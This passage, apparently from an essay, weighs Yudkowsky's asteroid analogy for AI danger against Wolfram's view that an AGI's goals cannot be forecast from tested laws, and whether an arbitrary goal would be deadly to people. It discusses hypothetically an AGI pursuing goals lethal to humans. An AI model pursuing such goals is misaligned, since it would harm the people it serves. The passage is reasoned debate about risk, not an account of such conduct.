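MIRI (2025), the research institute he co-founded, reports that he also objects to the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would talk about "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth. The comparison shows how confident he is, but it assumes that the outcome is similarly predictable, which Wolfram disputes. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested laws, whereas nobody has a tested law for predicting an AGI's goals.

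By listeners' accounts, Wolfram eventually focused on whether an arbitrary goal would usually be deadly to people, and ended by saying he could be convinced but wanted better-supported estimates. He seems to have thought of possible goals as something like the shapes of mollusc shells, most of which occur in nature. Irreducibility can't settle whether most goals would be deadly. If it ruled out all coarse-grained forecasts about AGI, it would undermine both Yudkowsky's warning and Wolfram's expectation that a stable ecosystem of AIs will emerge.
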